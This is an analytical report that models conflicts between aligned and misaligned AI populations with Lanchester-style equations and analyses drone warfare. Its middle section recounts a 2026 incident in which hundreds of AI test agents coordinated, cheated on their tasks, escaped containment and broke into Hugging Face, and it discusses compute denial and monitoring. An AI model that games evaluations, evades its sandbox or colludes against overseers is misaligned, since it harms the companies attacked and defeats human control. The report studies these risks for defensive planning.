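Lanchester's original equations give each side a stock of units that can only shrink. An AI population can recover, because anyone who has the model's weights and a free computer can replace a copy that an enemy has shut down. Human militaries also replace losses, but more slowly, through recruits and new equipment, as the RAF did with its aircraft in 1940.

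### Armies with a steady supply

Modellers had added replacement to Lanchester's equations by 1951, when Giamboni, Mengel and Dishington modified them for RAND in *Simplified Model of a Symmetric Tactical Air War* to describe how two air forces grow or shrink. *Direct and inverse solution of the Lanchester square law* (1994) covers any schedule of reinforcements. It also works backwards to calculate the two sides' effectiveness, which Engel had to estimate for Iwo Jima.

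The simplest schedule is a constant one. Suppose X receives g new units a day and Y receives h, and both sides have effectiveness a:

dx/dt = g − ay

dy/dt = h − ax

Subtracting the second equation from the first shows that the gap between the two sides, x − y, changes at the rate a(x − y) + g − h. X therefore wins if

x0 + g/a > y0 + h/a

The term g/a is the number of reinforcements that reach X in the average time one unit needs to destroy a target. If that time is 20 days, a supply of one unit a day is worth 20 extra units at the start. A side with 60 units can then beat one with 100 if its supply exceeds the enemy's by more than two units a day.

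McCartney (2022), in *Battling with Lanchester's equations in the classroom*, treats a war as a series of battles with reinforcements in between. He points out that a losing side can reverse the result with a single extra batch of troops, and that it needs fewer troops the earlier it acts. In the example of 60 units against 100, with no other reinforcements, the weaker side needs 40 more units to equal the stronger side on the first day but 66 on the tenth, because the gap grows by about 5% a day. Adding troops is most likely to work if the enemy notices too late to match the increase.

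Constant reinforcement does not respond to losses, whereas a real army sends more troops to a depleted front than to a full one. McCartney models this with reinforcements that fall linearly as the number of survivors rises. Suppose that each soldier puts a tenth of an enemy soldier out of action per battle, and that each side sends up to 50 reinforcements after a battle but none if 100 of its soldiers survive. Both sides then settle at about 91 soldiers, losing and replacing about nine in each battle, and neither side ever wins.

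*The solution of Lanchester's equations with inter-battle reinforcement strategies* (2021), also by McCartney, shows that constant reinforcement always ends in victory for one side, while reinforcement that varies linearly can end in stalemate. If reinforcement varies with the square of the number of survivors, the war can become chaotic, with fractal boundaries between the starting numbers that lead to different outcomes. In *When Lanchester met Richardson, the outcome was stalemate* (2015), MacKay combined attrition with Lewis Fry Richardson's arms-race equations and found that stalemate was the typical result.

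### Populations that copy themselves

AI copies could also multiply, with each running copy starting others. Adding a growth term to each of Lanchester's equations can represent this. The conditions for victory below are original to this report.

Suppose both populations grow at the same rate r:

dx/dt = rx − by

dy/dt = ry − ax

Without fighting, each population would grow by a factor of e^(rt) in time t. Dividing x and y by that factor cancels the growth terms, so the rescaled numbers obey the original square-law equations. A population reaches zero exactly when its rescaled number does, so the same side wins at the same time as it would without growth. The earlier fight of 100 units against 50 lasted 11 days and left 87 survivors. If both populations would have doubled in that time without fighting, the fight still lasts 11 days but leaves 173 survivors.

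The winner also stays the same under the linear law. The argument still holds when r is negative, which covers losses unrelated to the enemy, such as the non-combat losses in a teaching model from the Mathematical Association of America.

Now let X grow at rate r and Y at a different rate s. It is easiest to follow the ratio z = y/x, which changes at the rate

dz/dt = bz² − (r − s)z − a

If the right-hand side is negative at the start, z falls, and it keeps falling until Y has no units left. If it is positive, Y's relative numbers grow until X is gone. The tipping point is where the right-hand side is zero, so X wins if

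y0/x0 < [(r − s) + √((r − s)² + 4ab)] / (2b)

With equal growth rates, this reduces to the square law. If a = b = 1 and r − s = 1.5, the right-hand side is (1.5 + 2.5)/2 = 2, so X can beat an enemy up to twice its size.

How much growth helps a side depends on how fast the fighting destroys copies. Suppose each copy on either side removes enemy copies at rate a. To win, a side outnumbered z to one needs a growth rate that exceeds its opponent's by more than a(z − 1/z). For 30 misaligned copies against 70 aligned ones, that is about 1.9a. If each copy removes an enemy copy every 20 days and the aligned population does not grow, the misaligned population would have to double about once a week, before losses. At one removal per copy per hour, it would have to double about every 22 minutes.

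Software might reach either rate for a while, since starting a copy takes little more than loading the weights. But each new copy needs somewhere to run, and once a side has filled all its computers, it can only replace the copies it loses.

### Copies that restart on fixed hardware

Let K be the number of copies that X's computers can run and L the number that Y's can run. Each copy that the enemy shuts down restarts after an average time τ. With equal effectiveness a,

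dx/dt = (K − x)/τ − ay

dy/dt = (L − y)/τ − ax

Bellany (1999), in *Modelling War*, used these equations for human armies. In his version, K is the largest force that a society can keep in the field, and 1/τ measures how fast the society trains, equips and transports troops. He took the ceiling from ecology, where it is the number of animals a habitat can support.

The outcome depends on u = aτ, the number of enemy copies that one running copy shuts down in the time a copy takes to restart. If u is below 1 and neither side is eliminated, the numbers settle at

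x = (K − uL)/(1 − u²)

y = (L − uK)/(1 − u²)

The smaller side is eliminated only if L is at most uK, because only then can the larger side's copies shut down the smaller side's copies as quickly as they restart. The table applies this condition to capacities of 70 and 30.

| u | Larger side's running copies | Smaller side's running copies | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 30 | 2.3 |
| 0.1 | 68 | 23 | 2.9 |
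| 0.2 | 67 | 17 | 4.0 |
| 0.3 | 67 | 10 | 6.8 |
| 0.4 | 69 | 2 | 29 |
| 0.43 or more, up to 1 | 70 | 0 | – |

These results do not depend on the starting numbers. Unlike a force fighting under the original square law, a side that has lost nearly all of its copies recovers if its hardware is intact. The advantage of a larger capacity depends heavily on restart time. At u = 0.1, the ratio of running copies is only slightly higher than the ratio of capacities. At u = 0.3, it exceeds 5.4 to one, the ratio of strengths that the square law gives for 70 against 30.

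When u is above 1, one side again drives the other out. In this example, the larger side wins from any starting position until u reaches about 2.3. Above that, the smaller side can win with a surprise attack. At u = 4.5, it wins if the attack stops at least 52 of the larger side's 70 copies while all 30 of its own are running.

The two sides may also restart at different speeds. The smaller side's survival then depends on its own restart time, not its enemy's. Suppose 70 defending copies face 30 hostile ones. The defenders restart almost at once, and each finds and shuts down a hostile copy every 20 days. If hostile copies need five days to restart, about 12 of the 30 keep running, and if they need nine, none do.

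If all copies share a flaw, the attacker can repeat the same attack on every copy that comes back, so the effective restart time is the time it takes to fix the flaw.

### How well the model fits human wars

Bellany argued that stalemate is the normal state of modern war, using data that John Voevodsky published in 1971 on five wars, from the American Civil War to Vietnam. In each, the forces in the field grew quickly at first and then levelled off, as the equations predict. But armies mobilising towards a ceiling would level off in the same way even if they lost no one, so the curves are weak evidence about attrition. *War Duration*, a set of Florida State University lecture notes, adds that Voevodsky found the pattern for each side separately, whereas Bellany derived it only for both sides together, after assuming that they were equally effective and equally well supplied.

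Bellany used troop numbers and casualties to estimate u directly for the Western Front in the First World War. He found that each soldier put about 0.32 enemy soldiers out of action a year and that u was about 0.71, which is in the range for stalemate.

That estimate is inconsistent. Bellany assumes that after 1.3 years the British and French armies had reached 63% of their eventual five million men, which follows from the equations only if they started near zero. But he also gives the French two million men at the start. If the growth curve includes those men and his other figures stay the same, u rises to about 1.06, just outside the range for stalemate. His calculation therefore does not support his explanation of the war's length, though the explanation may still be correct.

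Bellany's account of how stalemates end is more useful here. A side holding a stable front can spare some effort to attack its enemy's supplies, either by slowing reinforcement or by lowering the ceiling. He suggests that bombing and an arms embargo did this to Iraq in 1990–91, before the ground war began. A small change in supply can turn a stable war into a one-sided one.

Suppose that u starts at 0.1 in the example of 70 copies against 30. The larger side can eliminate the smaller one by making restarts a little over four times slower, or by cutting the smaller side's capacity from 30 to 7. Shutting down every hostile copy once, without changing anything else, gains the larger side only a short pause.

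### What the fighting would wear down

The number of copies lost is therefore a poor measure of a side's losses, because the side can easily restart them as long as it still has one intact set of weights and computers to load it on. Its scarce resources are chips, electric power, access to data centres, and credentials (the passwords and digital keys that let a system use a computer). Spare sets of weights without chips are like reserves that an army cannot send to the front. In a related model of human forces, Atkinson and colleagues found that a side with large reserves gains more from being able to deploy more units at once than from being willing to accept more losses.

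The kind of war could depend on which part of this stock is attacked. Suppose again that each unit disables one enemy unit every 20 days. If the attack only stops a program, and the owner restarts it within an hour, u is about 0.002 and both sides run at nearly full capacity. If it closes an account that takes five days to replace, u is 0.25, and sides of 70 and 30 fall to about 67 and 13. If it destroys chips that take 90 days to replace, u is 4.5, so one side is driven out, and a surprise attack could decide which. Destroying chips would probably be slower than stopping programs, which would lower u, but chips take so much longer to replace that a physical war could still be decisive where a software war was not.

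A captured machine would lower one side's ceiling and raise the other's.

### How fast hardware and access come back

The total computing capacity of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, with a likely range of 2.7 to 4.1, according to *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), which summarises estimates by the research organisation Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts total sales by the end of 2025 at the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. About 16 million of these were running, assuming a chip takes three months to go from sale to operation.

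If the number of chips grows 3.3-fold a year, a side that lost half its chips but kept buying its usual share of new ones would regain its old number in about four months. It would still be behind its rivals, and after a year it would have about 85% of the chips it would have had without the loss. A side that lost all its chips would need seven months to regain its old number. These figures assume that the factories keep working and keep selling to the side that lost chips.

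Losing access to new chips could do more damage than losing some old ones. If misaligned systems held 30% of the world's compute and could buy no more, while the total grew 3.3-fold in a year, their share would fall to about 9% even if nobody attacked their hardware. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, published in 2025, projected slower growth of 2.25-fold a year, from a 1.65-fold increase in the number of chips and a 1.35-fold improvement in their quality. At that rate, their share would fall to about 13% after a year.

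The chips would keep working for some time, since Epoch AI estimates that they typically last three to six years. But Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* notes that the last two years of shipments would make up a large majority of all AI compute even if chips never wore out, so a side with only older chips would soon hold a small share of the total. Nvidia supplies over 60% of AI chip compute, and Google and Amazon account for most of the rest, so a few companies could enforce such a ban if they knew whom to exclude.

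New chips also need buildings and power. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that chips equivalent to 15 million H100s need over 10 gigawatts, about twice what New York City uses. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* gives OpenAI's capacity as 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 0.6 at the end of 2024. At that pace, OpenAI would have needed about six months to replace a lost 0.2-gigawatt site. A power cut at a site stops as many copies as a fire that destroys it, but the copies can restart when the power returns.

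Access to computers can disappear and return much faster. OpenAI rents its computers from other companies, mainly Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, so any of them could stop the copies running on its machines without damaging anything. OpenAI could then look for another provider. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably used fewer than 4 million of the 16 million H100 equivalents running at the end of 2025. The owners of the rest might lend some to the aligned side in an emergency, but misaligned systems could also rent some under false names.

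The legitimate owner can cancel a stolen key and issue a new one at once, while an intruder has to find another way in. The intruder therefore usually takes longer to restart, but the owner loses this advantage if the intruder controls the system that issues the keys.

According to the growth formula, chip supply matters little in a fast conflict. Suppose two sides are equally effective, but one side's compute grows 3.3-fold a year and the other's does not grow. If each unit removes an enemy unit every 20 days, the growing side can beat an enemy up to about 3% larger than itself. If removing a unit takes a year, it can beat an enemy up to about 76% larger.

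## What AI agents acting in large numbers have done so far

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents broke into computers belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is a copy of a model that works through a task on its own, using software tools. The attack is the closest event on record to a war between AI populations. Tests of agents on simulated networks add some evidence about the value of having more agents.

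### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents were copies of OpenAI's own models. OpenAI was testing how well they could exploit security flaws and had turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure their full ability. From July 7 it launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone and without internet access.

Some of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published in August 2026, the 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved. Agents that were stuck looked for ways to cheat, and some discovered they could leave messages for one another on a shared server. The 198 tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks agents discussed there.

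Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that about 1,200 agents joined this message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by July 13. About 700 of them took part in the attack. The investigators found that about 95% of these attacking agents were copies of one unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. The three investigators work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

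The agents were mainly trying to find out from Hugging Face's files how OpenAI scored the test. Less than 13 hours after first running their own code on one of Hugging Face's machines, they had administrator-level access to several groups of machines.

These agents soon formed a single side. Of the 533 agents active on the board during the main phase of the attack, more than 90% joined in, and some risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the others. But nearly all of them were copies of one model, many faced the same obstacle, and OpenAI had trained the research model to collaborate. Misaligned systems with different developers and goals might not unite so easily, and might waste their strength fighting one another.

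The attack cannot be used to estimate an exponent for Lanchester's laws, because neither side was wearing down the other's numbers. The agents ran on OpenAI's computers, which Hugging Face could not reach. When they took over a Hugging Face machine, they gained data, passwords and a base for further attacks, but not a place to run more copies.

### What the extra agents added

Wijk and colleagues believe the group reached some goals that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, however long it ran. For example, an agent stopped running once it submitted its answer, so it could not watch OpenAI's software score that answer, but some agents left behind programs that sent information about the scoring to the agents still running. The group clearly had an advantage over a single agent here, but without a similar run with fewer agents, nobody can tell how much better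 700 agents did than 70 would have.

Individual agents made the main breakthroughs. One found working passwords for Hugging Face accounts on July 10 and a way to read files on the company's servers early the next morning. The others learned of both discoveries through the board, and within hours hundreds had dropped other projects to join the attack. A larger group of agents is likely to make such a discovery sooner, but once one agent has made it, the others only have to read about it to use it.

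How much sooner depends on whether the agents look in different places. If 100 agents each pick one of 100 hiding places at random, they check only about 63, because some agents pick the same place. Checking 95 this way would take about 300 agents. If a coordinator gives each agent a different place, 100 agents can check them all.

The agents had this problem and partly solved it. One complained of "too many duplicate efforts" and began to hand out work. While it was active, it sent about 10% of the assignments on the board. Investigators picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that traced back to it. During the attack, other agents took over as coordinators and assigned agents to separate parts of the job. The group also developed rules for reserving shared equipment and vetoing risky actions.

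These rules did not always work. One agent announced a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for objections and then went ahead. Another told the others to wait but still found its work overwritten. The board became so cluttered that two agents, hours apart, independently invented private mailboxes. Of about 63,000 ordinary messages, 30% were questions or requests and only 11% reported results.

The ammunition records from Kursk suggest that researchers should count attacks as well as agents. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's reconstruction of about 17,600 actions between July 9 and 13, an average of about 25 for each of the 700 agents. To see whether activity rose in proportion to the number of agents, researchers would have to compare the actions in each hour with the number of agents then running.

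Large numbers of agents also attract attention. On July 4, during an earlier round of tests, agents crashed the shared server with traffic, and the investigation that followed revealed that they had taken control of it. A monitoring tool had raised an alert on June 27, but OpenAI's on-call staff decided that the test could continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warnings.

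How well the agents worked together is less certain than how many there were. Wijk and colleagues had six days to study an enormous record and relied on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of it. They warn that the copies may have exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the attackers were.

### Many attempts at one network

In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, on a simulated company network. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model completed every step in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

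By May the results had improved. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, Mythos Preview completed the same attack in six of ten attempts, and an attack on a simulated industrial control system in three of ten. Epoch AI explains that Mythos Preview had two versions and that the later one was much stronger. If the true success rate rose from 30% to 60%, one attempt with the later version was about as likely to succeed as 2.6 independent attempts with the older one. But with only ten attempts for each version, chance alone could produce a difference of this size.

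If each attempt has a 30% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.7^k

The second attempt adds 21 percentage points to the chance of success, the tenth adds about one and the twentieth adds 0.03. Doubling the number of attempts at most doubles that chance. But if there are many networks to attack, the attacker can send each copy to a different one. Ten copies would then break into three networks on average and 20 copies into six, so the number of break-ins would grow in proportion to the number of copies until the targets ran out.

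Attempts by copies of the same model are unlikely to be independent, because when one copy fails on a network, the others will often fail for the same reason. Suppose a model succeeds 60% of the time on half of all networks and never on the rest. Its average success rate is 30%, but extra copies help much less than they would if it had a 30% chance on every network.

| Copies attacking one network | Chance of success if every network is equally hard | Chance of success if half the networks are beyond the model |
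|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 51% | 42% |
| 3 | 66% | 47% |
| 5 | 83% | 49% |
| 10 | 97% | 50% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 50% |

We can't tell from AISI's results which column is more realistic, because all ten attempts were on the same network. OpenAI's 198 unsolved tasks suggest that no number of copies would succeed against some targets.

Copies that share their progress can do much better than copies that work separately. If the 32 steps are equally hard, a 30% chance of completing them all implies a chance of about 96.3% at each step. If two copies try every step and both move on when either succeeds, they complete the whole attack about 96% of the time. If they work separately, the chance that at least one completes it is 51%. A second copy that shares progress therefore more than triples the chance of success, but a third can add no more than about four percentage points. The calculation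 also assumes that failures are random. If both copies get stuck at the same step for the same reason, sharing progress does not help.

AISI's simulated network had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. In a real network, a failed attempt can warn the defenders and make the next one harder. Extra copies might then reduce the attacker's chances, as in Spey and Rogozinski's model, where detecting one intruder exposes every other intruder using the same method.

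Researchers at AISI also compared using a fixed amount of compute for one long attempt with splitting it across several shorter ones in parallel (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*). Parallel attempts helped most with questions that need no tools, such as medical ones, and least with tasks where a model changes a computer environment step by step. Hacking is more like the second kind, but this comparison did not include the cyber tests.

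In AISI's set of shorter hacking challenges, all ten models were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) per attempt. A side with spare compute might therefore gain more by letting each copy work longer than by starting more copies.

McFadyen and colleagues also let a single copy submit many answers to the same problem. This raised the share of problems solved by 11% to 71% of its initial level, depending on the test, and 90% of each gain came within three to 14 submissions. Newer models succeeded mainly because they could solve harder problems and solved them more reliably. Extra copies can compensate for poor reliability, but they add little if the model cannot solve the problem at all.

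Any particular success rate will soon be out of date. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports a February 2026 estimate that the length of cyber tasks models can complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Two later models, including Mythos Preview, substantially exceeded that trend.

### AI on the defending side

Hugging Face also used AI, mostly to understand the attack. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an AI system that sorts security alerts helped detect the intrusion. The company then used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events and work out what the attackers had done and which passwords they had touched. This took hours instead of the usual days.

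Log analysis is well suited to large numbers of copies of an agent because each can take a different part, but someone still has to combine and check their findings. Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 of computing credits on their investigation, and their agents wrote well over a thousand pages. The investigators could not check everything, and some of the agents' errors went unnoticed for some time. Doubling the number of agents would have produced more pages without giving the investigators more time to read them.

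The defenders stopped the attack by removing the attackers' access. Hugging Face closed the flaws they had used, cancelled stolen passwords and rebuilt the affected machines. By July 13 it had locked out the remaining agents. After the intrusion, which took place over a weekend, it also changed its alert system so that a serious warning reaches a member of staff within minutes on any day.

A repair can help only briefly against attackers that keep finding new flaws. OpenAI took the compromised server offline on July 5, blocked the known route into it and restarted the tests on July 7. The next day, agents began using a different, previously unknown flaw to reach the internet. On July 19, copies of another unreleased model found digital keys and code that earlier agents had left on the server and used them to regain control of it, which didn't require the earlier agents to still be running.

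After the incident, OpenAI tested a system in which a second AI model reviews an agent's risky actions before they take effect. In preliminary tests on records of the attack, the system would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run. But the attackers had not been trying to fool this reviewer, and agents that knew about it might have behaved differently.

OpenAI has also used its models to search its own critical systems for vulnerabilities. Once a flaw is found, the software's maker has to fix it and customers have to install the fix. Willison (2026) notes that an update to the server software used in the tests credits OpenAI with finding eight flaws. Each fix protects every machine that installs it, so the value of a discovery depends more on how many machines share the flaw than on how many AI copies searched for it.

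### When many copies fail at once

At about 01:30 on July 12, a large fraction of the agents on the message board stopped at the same time, including the main coordinators of the attack. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process probably ended these agents' runs, since the agents had not discussed running out of time. Activity had already fallen sharply by the time Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents.

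Lanchester's equations cannot produce such a drop, because they tie each side's losses to a steady rate of enemy fire. The epidemic models don't produce one either, because malware in them needs time to spread. Even without a shared weakness, copies can all stop at once if they depend on the same computers or if their owner shuts them down, as OpenAI did with the research model and its close relatives later in July.

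A shared mistake can waste the effort of a large group without stopping any of its members, and adding more copies that share the mistake does not correct it. The agents had worked out within hours how to produce the correct answers to their tasks, but they wrongly believed that the scoring system would read their records and reject answers they had obtained by cheating. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, submitting the answers would have earned full marks. Hundreds of agents instead spent days trying to fool a check that did not exist, and much of the attack on Hugging Face served the same purpose.

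Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the models' safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish a defender studying malicious code from an attacker. Running more copies of those models would not have helped. The company switched to GLM-5.2, a model with publicly available weights that it could run on its own computers.

A numerical advantage gives some protection against a sudden loss. If 70 aligned copies face 30 equally effective misaligned ones under the square law, the aligned side can lose up to 57% of its copies at the start and still win. Halfway through the fight, it outnumbers the misaligned side by more than four to one and could survive a sudden loss of 77% of its remaining copies, so a weakness shared by the aligned copies is most dangerous at the beginning.

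If a weakness stops every copy of a model, running a second model helps more than running extra copies. Suppose the enemy has a 10% chance of finding such a weakness in any model before the fight starts. If the aligned side runs 70 copies of one model, it has a 10% chance of losing them all. If it instead runs 35 copies each of two unrelated models, that chance falls to 1%. If it loses only one model, the other model's 35 copies can still defeat the enemy's 30.

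Dividing the 70 copies among three models gives less protection than dividing them between two. The aligned side would lose the fight if any two of the three failed, because the remaining 23 copies would be too few. The chance of that is 2.8%.

These figures assume that the models' weaknesses are unrelated, which may not be true of models from the same developer. The attack on Hugging Face involved copies of both GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released to the public, and the research model, which it never intended to release. A developer's instructions can also affect all its models at once. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, using the software and instructions from its public coding product cut the models' tendency to attack off-limits systems to less than 1% of its previous level.

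## Drones and other autonomous weapons

A thousand new copies of an AI model can be running within minutes, but each drone has to be built in a factory and launched within reach of a target. In a physical fight, the square law applies only if nearly all of a side's weapons are in range, they find targets quickly, and they switch to a new target as soon as they have destroyed the last one. AI control could help weapons find and switch targets, but it does less to get them within range.

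### How close drones come to the square law

The growing range of drones makes it easier to concentrate fire. In Ukraine, infantry units fly small quadcopters from positions 3 to 10 km behind the front, according to Xen and Creedican's *The Arsenal of Autonomy*. The better teams can now hit targets more than 50 km away, about twice as far as a year earlier. Doubling the range roughly doubles the length of front from which crews can attack the same target, so they can combine their fire without gathering in one place. This matters because cheap sensors and long-range weapons have made it deadly to gather forces together, as Jensen (2026) argues in *The Art of Swarming*.

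AI's effect on finding targets is harder to judge. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) report in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that the US military used Claude, through a system called Maven, to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war against Iran. But a long list of targets may still leave out launchers that are moved or hidden.

AI can also help the side that hides. ScienceBlog describes a RAND proposal for "fog of war machines", software that coordinates decoys, fakes radio traffic and moves troops while no satellite is overhead. MacKay's formula for mixed forces gives a rough value for decoys. If 100 real drones fly with 100 decoys and the enemy can't tell them apart, average effectiveness halves but the number of targets doubles. Under the square law, this makes the force twice as strong as the 100 drones alone. Adding about 41 real drones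 would have the same effect, so the decoys are the better buy if each costs less than about 41% of a real drone.

ScienceBlog adds that combining data from many sensors is "NP-hard", and that even a superintelligent AI could not get around this. The term means that no known method solves every case quickly. But an approximation may be good enough to aim a missile, so missing information probably protects the hider better than the difficulty of the calculation does.

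Weapons need to share information to switch fire quickly. CNAS (2024), a Washington research organisation, found that most drones in Ukraine still had human pilots and were not broadly networked. Xen and Creedican see only the beginnings of swarming since then. AI pilots that shared a picture of the battlefield could avoid sending more drones at a tank that one had already destroyed.

A simpler reason many drones depart from the square law is that they explode when they hit something. Lanchester's riflemen keep shooting until the enemy hits them, but a one-way drone can attack only once, even if nobody shoots at it. If one in ten hits, 1,000 drones destroy 100 targets and 2,000 destroy 200, so the number of targets destroyed grows linearly with the number of drones. Even reusable drones in Ukraine rarely survive more than several missions, according to Xen and Creedican.

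These drones are more like ammunition than soldiers. The crews and launch sites behind them are the units that keep fighting, and the square law might apply to those because destroying an enemy crew reduces return fire.

A large reserve of drones also adds less than the square law implies. The battalion that Xen and Creedican recommend would fly 50 to 100 drones at once and keep thousands in stock. If one such battalion has 3,000 drones and an equally effective enemy has 1,000, but each flies only 100 at a time, the larger stock gives a threefold advantage instead of a ninefold one, as in Weiss's formula for armies that fight in small groups.

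### RAND's case for numbers

*How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, a RAND report by Burdette and colleagues (2026), makes the best-known recent case for fighting with large numbers of cheap machines. It recommends that the US military look for ways to exploit mass and deception. ScienceBlog illustrates the argument with 300 advanced autonomous fighters against 950 simpler ones. Each advanced fighter is nine times as lethal as a simpler one, the same advantage RAND estimates for the Me 262 over the P-51. Under the square law, the simpler fighters would win with about 304 aircraft left.

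ScienceBlog also describes the advanced fighters as able to kill nine enemies for each fighter they lose. Under the square law, that exchange ratio holds only when the two sides have equal numbers. With 300 against 950, the advanced side begins by killing fewer than three enemies for each loss. If it killed nine for each loss regardless of the numbers on each side, the fight would follow the linear law, and the 300 would destroy all 950 and lose about 106.

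Air combat data are closer to the linear law, with exponents between about 0.8 and 1.3 in the better-recorded campaigns. If the exponent were 1.3 for both sides, the side with cheap aircraft would need 5.4 of them for each advanced one to cancel a ninefold advantage.

The choice of law matters because the aircraft differ in cost. According to ScienceBlog, RAND estimates that a piloted Chinese J-20 costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter similar to the experimental XQ-58 Valkyrie would. The table combines that cost ratio with the ninefold advantage in lethality, but only as an illustration, since the lethality figure comes from two 1945 aircraft.

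| Exponent | Cheap aircraft needed per advanced one | Cost compared with the advanced force |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (square law) | 3 | 64% |
| 1.3 | 5.4 | 115% |
| 1 (linear law) | 9 | 191% |

The cheap force costs less only if the exponent is above about 1.4. Evidence from past air campaigns suggests a lower exponent, so the force's price advantage would not be enough. Networked robotic aircraft might concentrate their fire better than human pilots did, but that would need testing.

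RAND also suggests, according to ScienceBlog, that nine to one is about the largest advantage in quality a side can expect against a sophisticated opponent. Vernon points out in *Imagining the Drone Air Force* that air battles often have exchange ratios of 10 or 20 to one, and that the American F-15 has 104 kills and no losses. With a twentyfold advantage in effectiveness, an advanced aircraft would be worth 4.5 cheap ones even under the square law, which would cancel nearly all of the saving from buying the cheap ones. But these ratios partly reflect better pilots and radar, and sometimes unsophisticated opponents, so they don't refute RAND's limit.

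The Me 262 is an awkward example for the square law. *The Messerschmitt 262 Jet Fighter*, an article in a Royal Air Force journal, describes a wide gap between what people expected of the jet and what it achieved. Pumpkin (2025), a member of a firearms forum, quotes an account of 18 March 1945, when 37 Me 262s attacked 1,221 American bombers with 632 escorting fighters. Even with the jets' ninefold advantage, the escorts should have been about 32 times as strong under the square law, but the jets still shot down 12 bombers and a fighter. A forum post is weak evidence, but the numbers illustrate how a fast aircraft can attack one part of a formation and leave before most of the escorts get into range.

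Adding more cheap weapons also cannot supply an ability that all of them lack. Atherton's *U.S. Military Needs More Drones, Not Better Ones* describes an older simulation in which small drones did much better in groups of two or three than alone. Three together still usually failed to match one Reaper, a large American drone, especially at night or in cloud.

Only RAND's argument about cost still holds, and only where the price gap is large enough. An FPV drone, which a pilot steers through its camera, costs about €1,000 according to Small Wars Journal (2026). NDTV's *America's Battlefield Dominance Is Under Serious Threat* reports that Ukrainian drone boats costing $300,000 each have sunk 13 Russian vessels, and that such boats can destroy warships worth hundreds of millions. Ukraine could lose several hundred boats for each of those warships and still spend less than Russia lost. This calculation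 works under the linear law. RAND's conclusion is also more cautious than the 950-to-300 example suggests. Homeland Security News Wire's article, which has the same title as the report, says that cheap systems could gain a growing cost advantage "for some applications", while expensive ones keep important roles.

### Costs that do not appear as losses

Montgomery, Sharp and Hacker (2024), of the American research institute the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, argue for expensive weapons in *Quality Has a Quality All Its Own*. They say high-performance weapons are particularly good at inflicting "virtual attrition", the fighting power an enemy loses by protecting itself, for example by keeping ships out of range or using fighters as escorts instead of for attacks.

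Suppose an air force holds back 30 of its 100 aircraft because it fears a stealthy missile. The 70 that still fight have 70% of the original strength under the linear law and 49% under the square law. A count of destroyed aircraft would not include this reduction, because the air force has lost none.

Cheap weapons can also have this effect. NDTV's column describes the US Navy as extremely cautious about bringing its carriers within range of Iranian fire near the Strait of Hormuz, though Iran's drones cost Iran only $7,000 to $35,000 each. Virtual attrition is therefore a good reason not to judge weapons by kills alone, but a weaker reason to prefer expensive ones. The relevant measure is how much the enemy gives up to avoid a weapon, compared with the weapon's cost.

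### Salvos and interception

Lanchester's equations have no term for shooting down incoming fire because soldiers cannot intercept bullets, but defenders can shoot down missiles and drones. In 1995, Wayne Hughes of the US Naval Postgraduate School published a model of missile battles between warships that includes interception. The US Army War College's *Drones and the Changing Character of War* treats Hughes's model and Lanchester's laws as the two theories that govern mass on the battlefield.

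In Hughes's model, the two sides exchange salvos, groups of missiles that arrive together. Suppose X has x units and each sends f accurate missiles. Y has y units, each of which can intercept d missiles per salvo and survives until it has taken w hits. Then

Y's losses = (fx − dy)/w

Y loses nothing if the result is negative, and it cannot lose more units than it has. The same equation with the roles reversed gives X's losses.

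For example, suppose Y has ten launchers that can each intercept three drones per salvo, or 30 in total. Each launcher takes two hits to destroy.

| Drones arriving together | Drones that get through | Launchers destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 30 | 0 | 0 |
| 40 | 10 | 5 |
| 50 | 20 | 10 |
| 60 | 30 | 10 |

An attack with 30 drones does no damage, and one with 50 destroys everything. No single exponent describes how damage grows with the number of drones. Below the threshold of 30, adding drones has no effect unless the total passes 30. At 40 drones, adding 10% more raises the damage by 40%. Beyond 50, more drones do no further damage.

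Timing matters as much as numbers. Two waves of 30 drones destroy nothing, but the same 60 arriving together would be more than enough. AI could be good at coordinating launches from many sites, so a side with better AI could get more from the same stock of drones.

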